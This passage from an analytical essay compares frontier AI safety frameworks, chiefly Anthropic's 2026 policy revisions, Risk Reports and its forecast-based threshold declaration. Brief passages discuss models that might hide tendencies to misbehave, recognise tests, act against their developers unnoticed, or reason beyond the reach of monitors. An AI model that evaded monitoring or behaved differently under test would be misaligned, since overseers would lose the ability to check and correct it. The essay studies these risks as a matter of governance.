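By early 2026 Anthropic could also no longer easily rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic (2026) wrote on 10 February that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but still published a report on the model's sabotage risk. Crossing the threshold would have required a similar analysis, so publishing the report made it less important to be certain that the model was below it.

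Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. It explained that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected, and that the science of evaluation could not establish whether a model had crossed them. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, but this did not show how large the risk was. A large laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results.

Anthropic added its own safeguards despite the ambiguity. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would clearly signal to governments and competitors that they should act as well, but "we cannot rule it out" turned out to be a weak argument for persuading them.

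Anthropic's other two reasons were that governments had become less interested in regulating AI and that one company alone might be unable to achieve the safeguards for higher levels. It cited a RAND report that calls the strongest security standard for AI models, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic decided against redefining the higher levels to make them easy to meet because it thought this would defeat their purpose.

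In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI describes the original policy's promise to pause as a commitment to stop development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The new policy drops that general promise. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful one will lose its influence. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

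### What replaced the earlier commitments

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest on 2 December. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For simple biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards, and it expects this to meet its recommendation for the industry. For automated AI research, its plan is much further from its recommendation, which is that companies make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic plans steps in that direction, such as experimental security projects and complete records of its AI development, but says it cannot guarantee the result alone.

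The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress. One goal, set in February 2026, was to find ways around its biological and chemical filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal with an automated system in October, almost three months early. The company can therefore set a measurable goal for a safeguard even when nobody can measure the risk of a biological attack. But the goals are not binding, and the company can change them.

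The most important addition for unmeasured risks is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In it, the company must describe each main danger, the evidence, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and say whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also admit when it thinks a model poses a large risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

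Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how such an argument works without a decisive test. The company's case that its models will not cause a catastrophe by acting against human wishes consists of eight claims. One is that the models very probably have no severe, widespread and unknown tendency to misbehave. Four smaller claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way Anthropic trained these models, and its tests of their behaviour. Anthropic considers some of these only "somewhat unlikely" to be wrong about such a tendency, and hopes that they are more convincing together. They are only if they do not share a weakness. If models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, a possibility it lists among the limitations, several of the claims may be weaker at once.

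Outside reviewers can challenge this reasoning. The policy requires a full external review when a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic also began external reviews before it had to.

### Hard promises and conditional ones

Holden Karnofsky, one of the originators of if-then commitments, now works at Anthropic. Writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. They have a good case, because a promise to stop matters most when stopping is hard, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it reached the levels where keeping it would have been hardest. A fixed threshold also forces a decision at a definite time, whereas a series of reports can describe a slowly growing danger without any of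 them leading to a halt.

Karnofsky replies that the old policy was never as binding as it looked. Anthropic could always revise it, and had warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. This is a fair defence against the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, but it also supports the critics' broader point that a company's own policy cannot bind it for long.

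Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold and one of two conditions holds. Either it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or it has strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a strong case that it has its own catastrophic risks under control. Neither condition holds if a single competitor is close behind and careless. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

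In 2025, the company responded to uncertainty about its own model by adding protection, but under its new policy, uncertainty about competitors removes the duty to delay. OpenAI is stricter about competitors. If one releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own, but only if it rigorously confirms this, announces the change, keeps its protections stronger than the competitor's, and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

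### A threshold that Anthropic crossed by forecast

The automated research threshold soon showed how much the new policy depends on judgement. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Twice the rate means two years of progress in one, so if the effective computing power behind the best models normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold (9 × 9). To apply this test, Anthropic has to estimate how fast AI would have improved without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Anthropic says the threshold has been hard to apply.

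In early November, METR's *Review of the “Risks from automated R&D” section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In its wider study of Anthropic, METR found that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations. The reviewers already had unusually good access, so more disclosure alone would not have settled the question.

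On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, in a revised investor prospectus quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Few decisions go further against the limiting rule, since Anthropic relied on a forecast to declare that it had reached a danger level.

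On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still considers a complete stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for laws that would require risk assessments and limit the speed of AI development, and presents the company's own steps as voluntary. Anthropic's policy leaves it free to pause whenever it thinks it should. It is also free to end such a pause, which is one reason to want the law Amodei proposes.

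### Google DeepMind and Meta

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework defines "critical capability levels" and sets earlier alert thresholds, so that the company has time to respond before a model reaches them. It differs from OpenAI's framework mainly by including a critical level for manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI has no tier for this risk. Defining a level gives the company something to test against, although it does not produce a good test.

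Google DeepMind also describes its approach to models that might act against their developers as exploratory. As a proxy for the risk, it looks for the abilities such a model would need, especially the ability to reason about its own situation and to act unnoticed. While a model still reasons in readable text, automated monitoring of that text can provide some protection. Once the model can reason without readable text, the company needs other safeguards, which researchers are still developing.

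Meta's first framework, from February 2025, is narrower. It covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, leaving out loss of control and manipulation. It starts from particular catastrophes and works back to what a model would have to contribute. Its criteria for including a catastrophe influenced OpenAI's, but they do not include measurability. Meta promised to stop development if a model would uniquely enable one of these catastrophes and the company could not reduce the risk. A model that helped a great deal but was not the decisive factor would fall below this threshold, though Meta would still not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk.

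The table shows how each framework deals with a risk for which the company has no valid test. Most combine several responses.

| Framework | Main response | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | Research the risk, or assume the threshold is crossed | Autonomous replication goes on a research list. In tracked categories, OpenAI has assumed that a threshold is crossed when it could not rule this out. Persuasion is omitted. |
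| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) | Use a proxy, or monitor after release | Tiers for loss of control describe related abilities, such as evading detection. For manipulation, OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring. |
| Anthropic, policy from October 2024 to February 2026 | Assume the threshold is crossed | Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, and otherwise added safeguards. |
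| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Rely on judgement | Risk Reports argue from several kinds of evidence, sometimes with outside review. Anthropic can declare a threshold met on the basis of a forecast. |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Use a proxy | Tests look for the reasoning and stealth that a model would need to act against its developers. |
| Meta (February 2025) | Omit the risk | The framework covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. |
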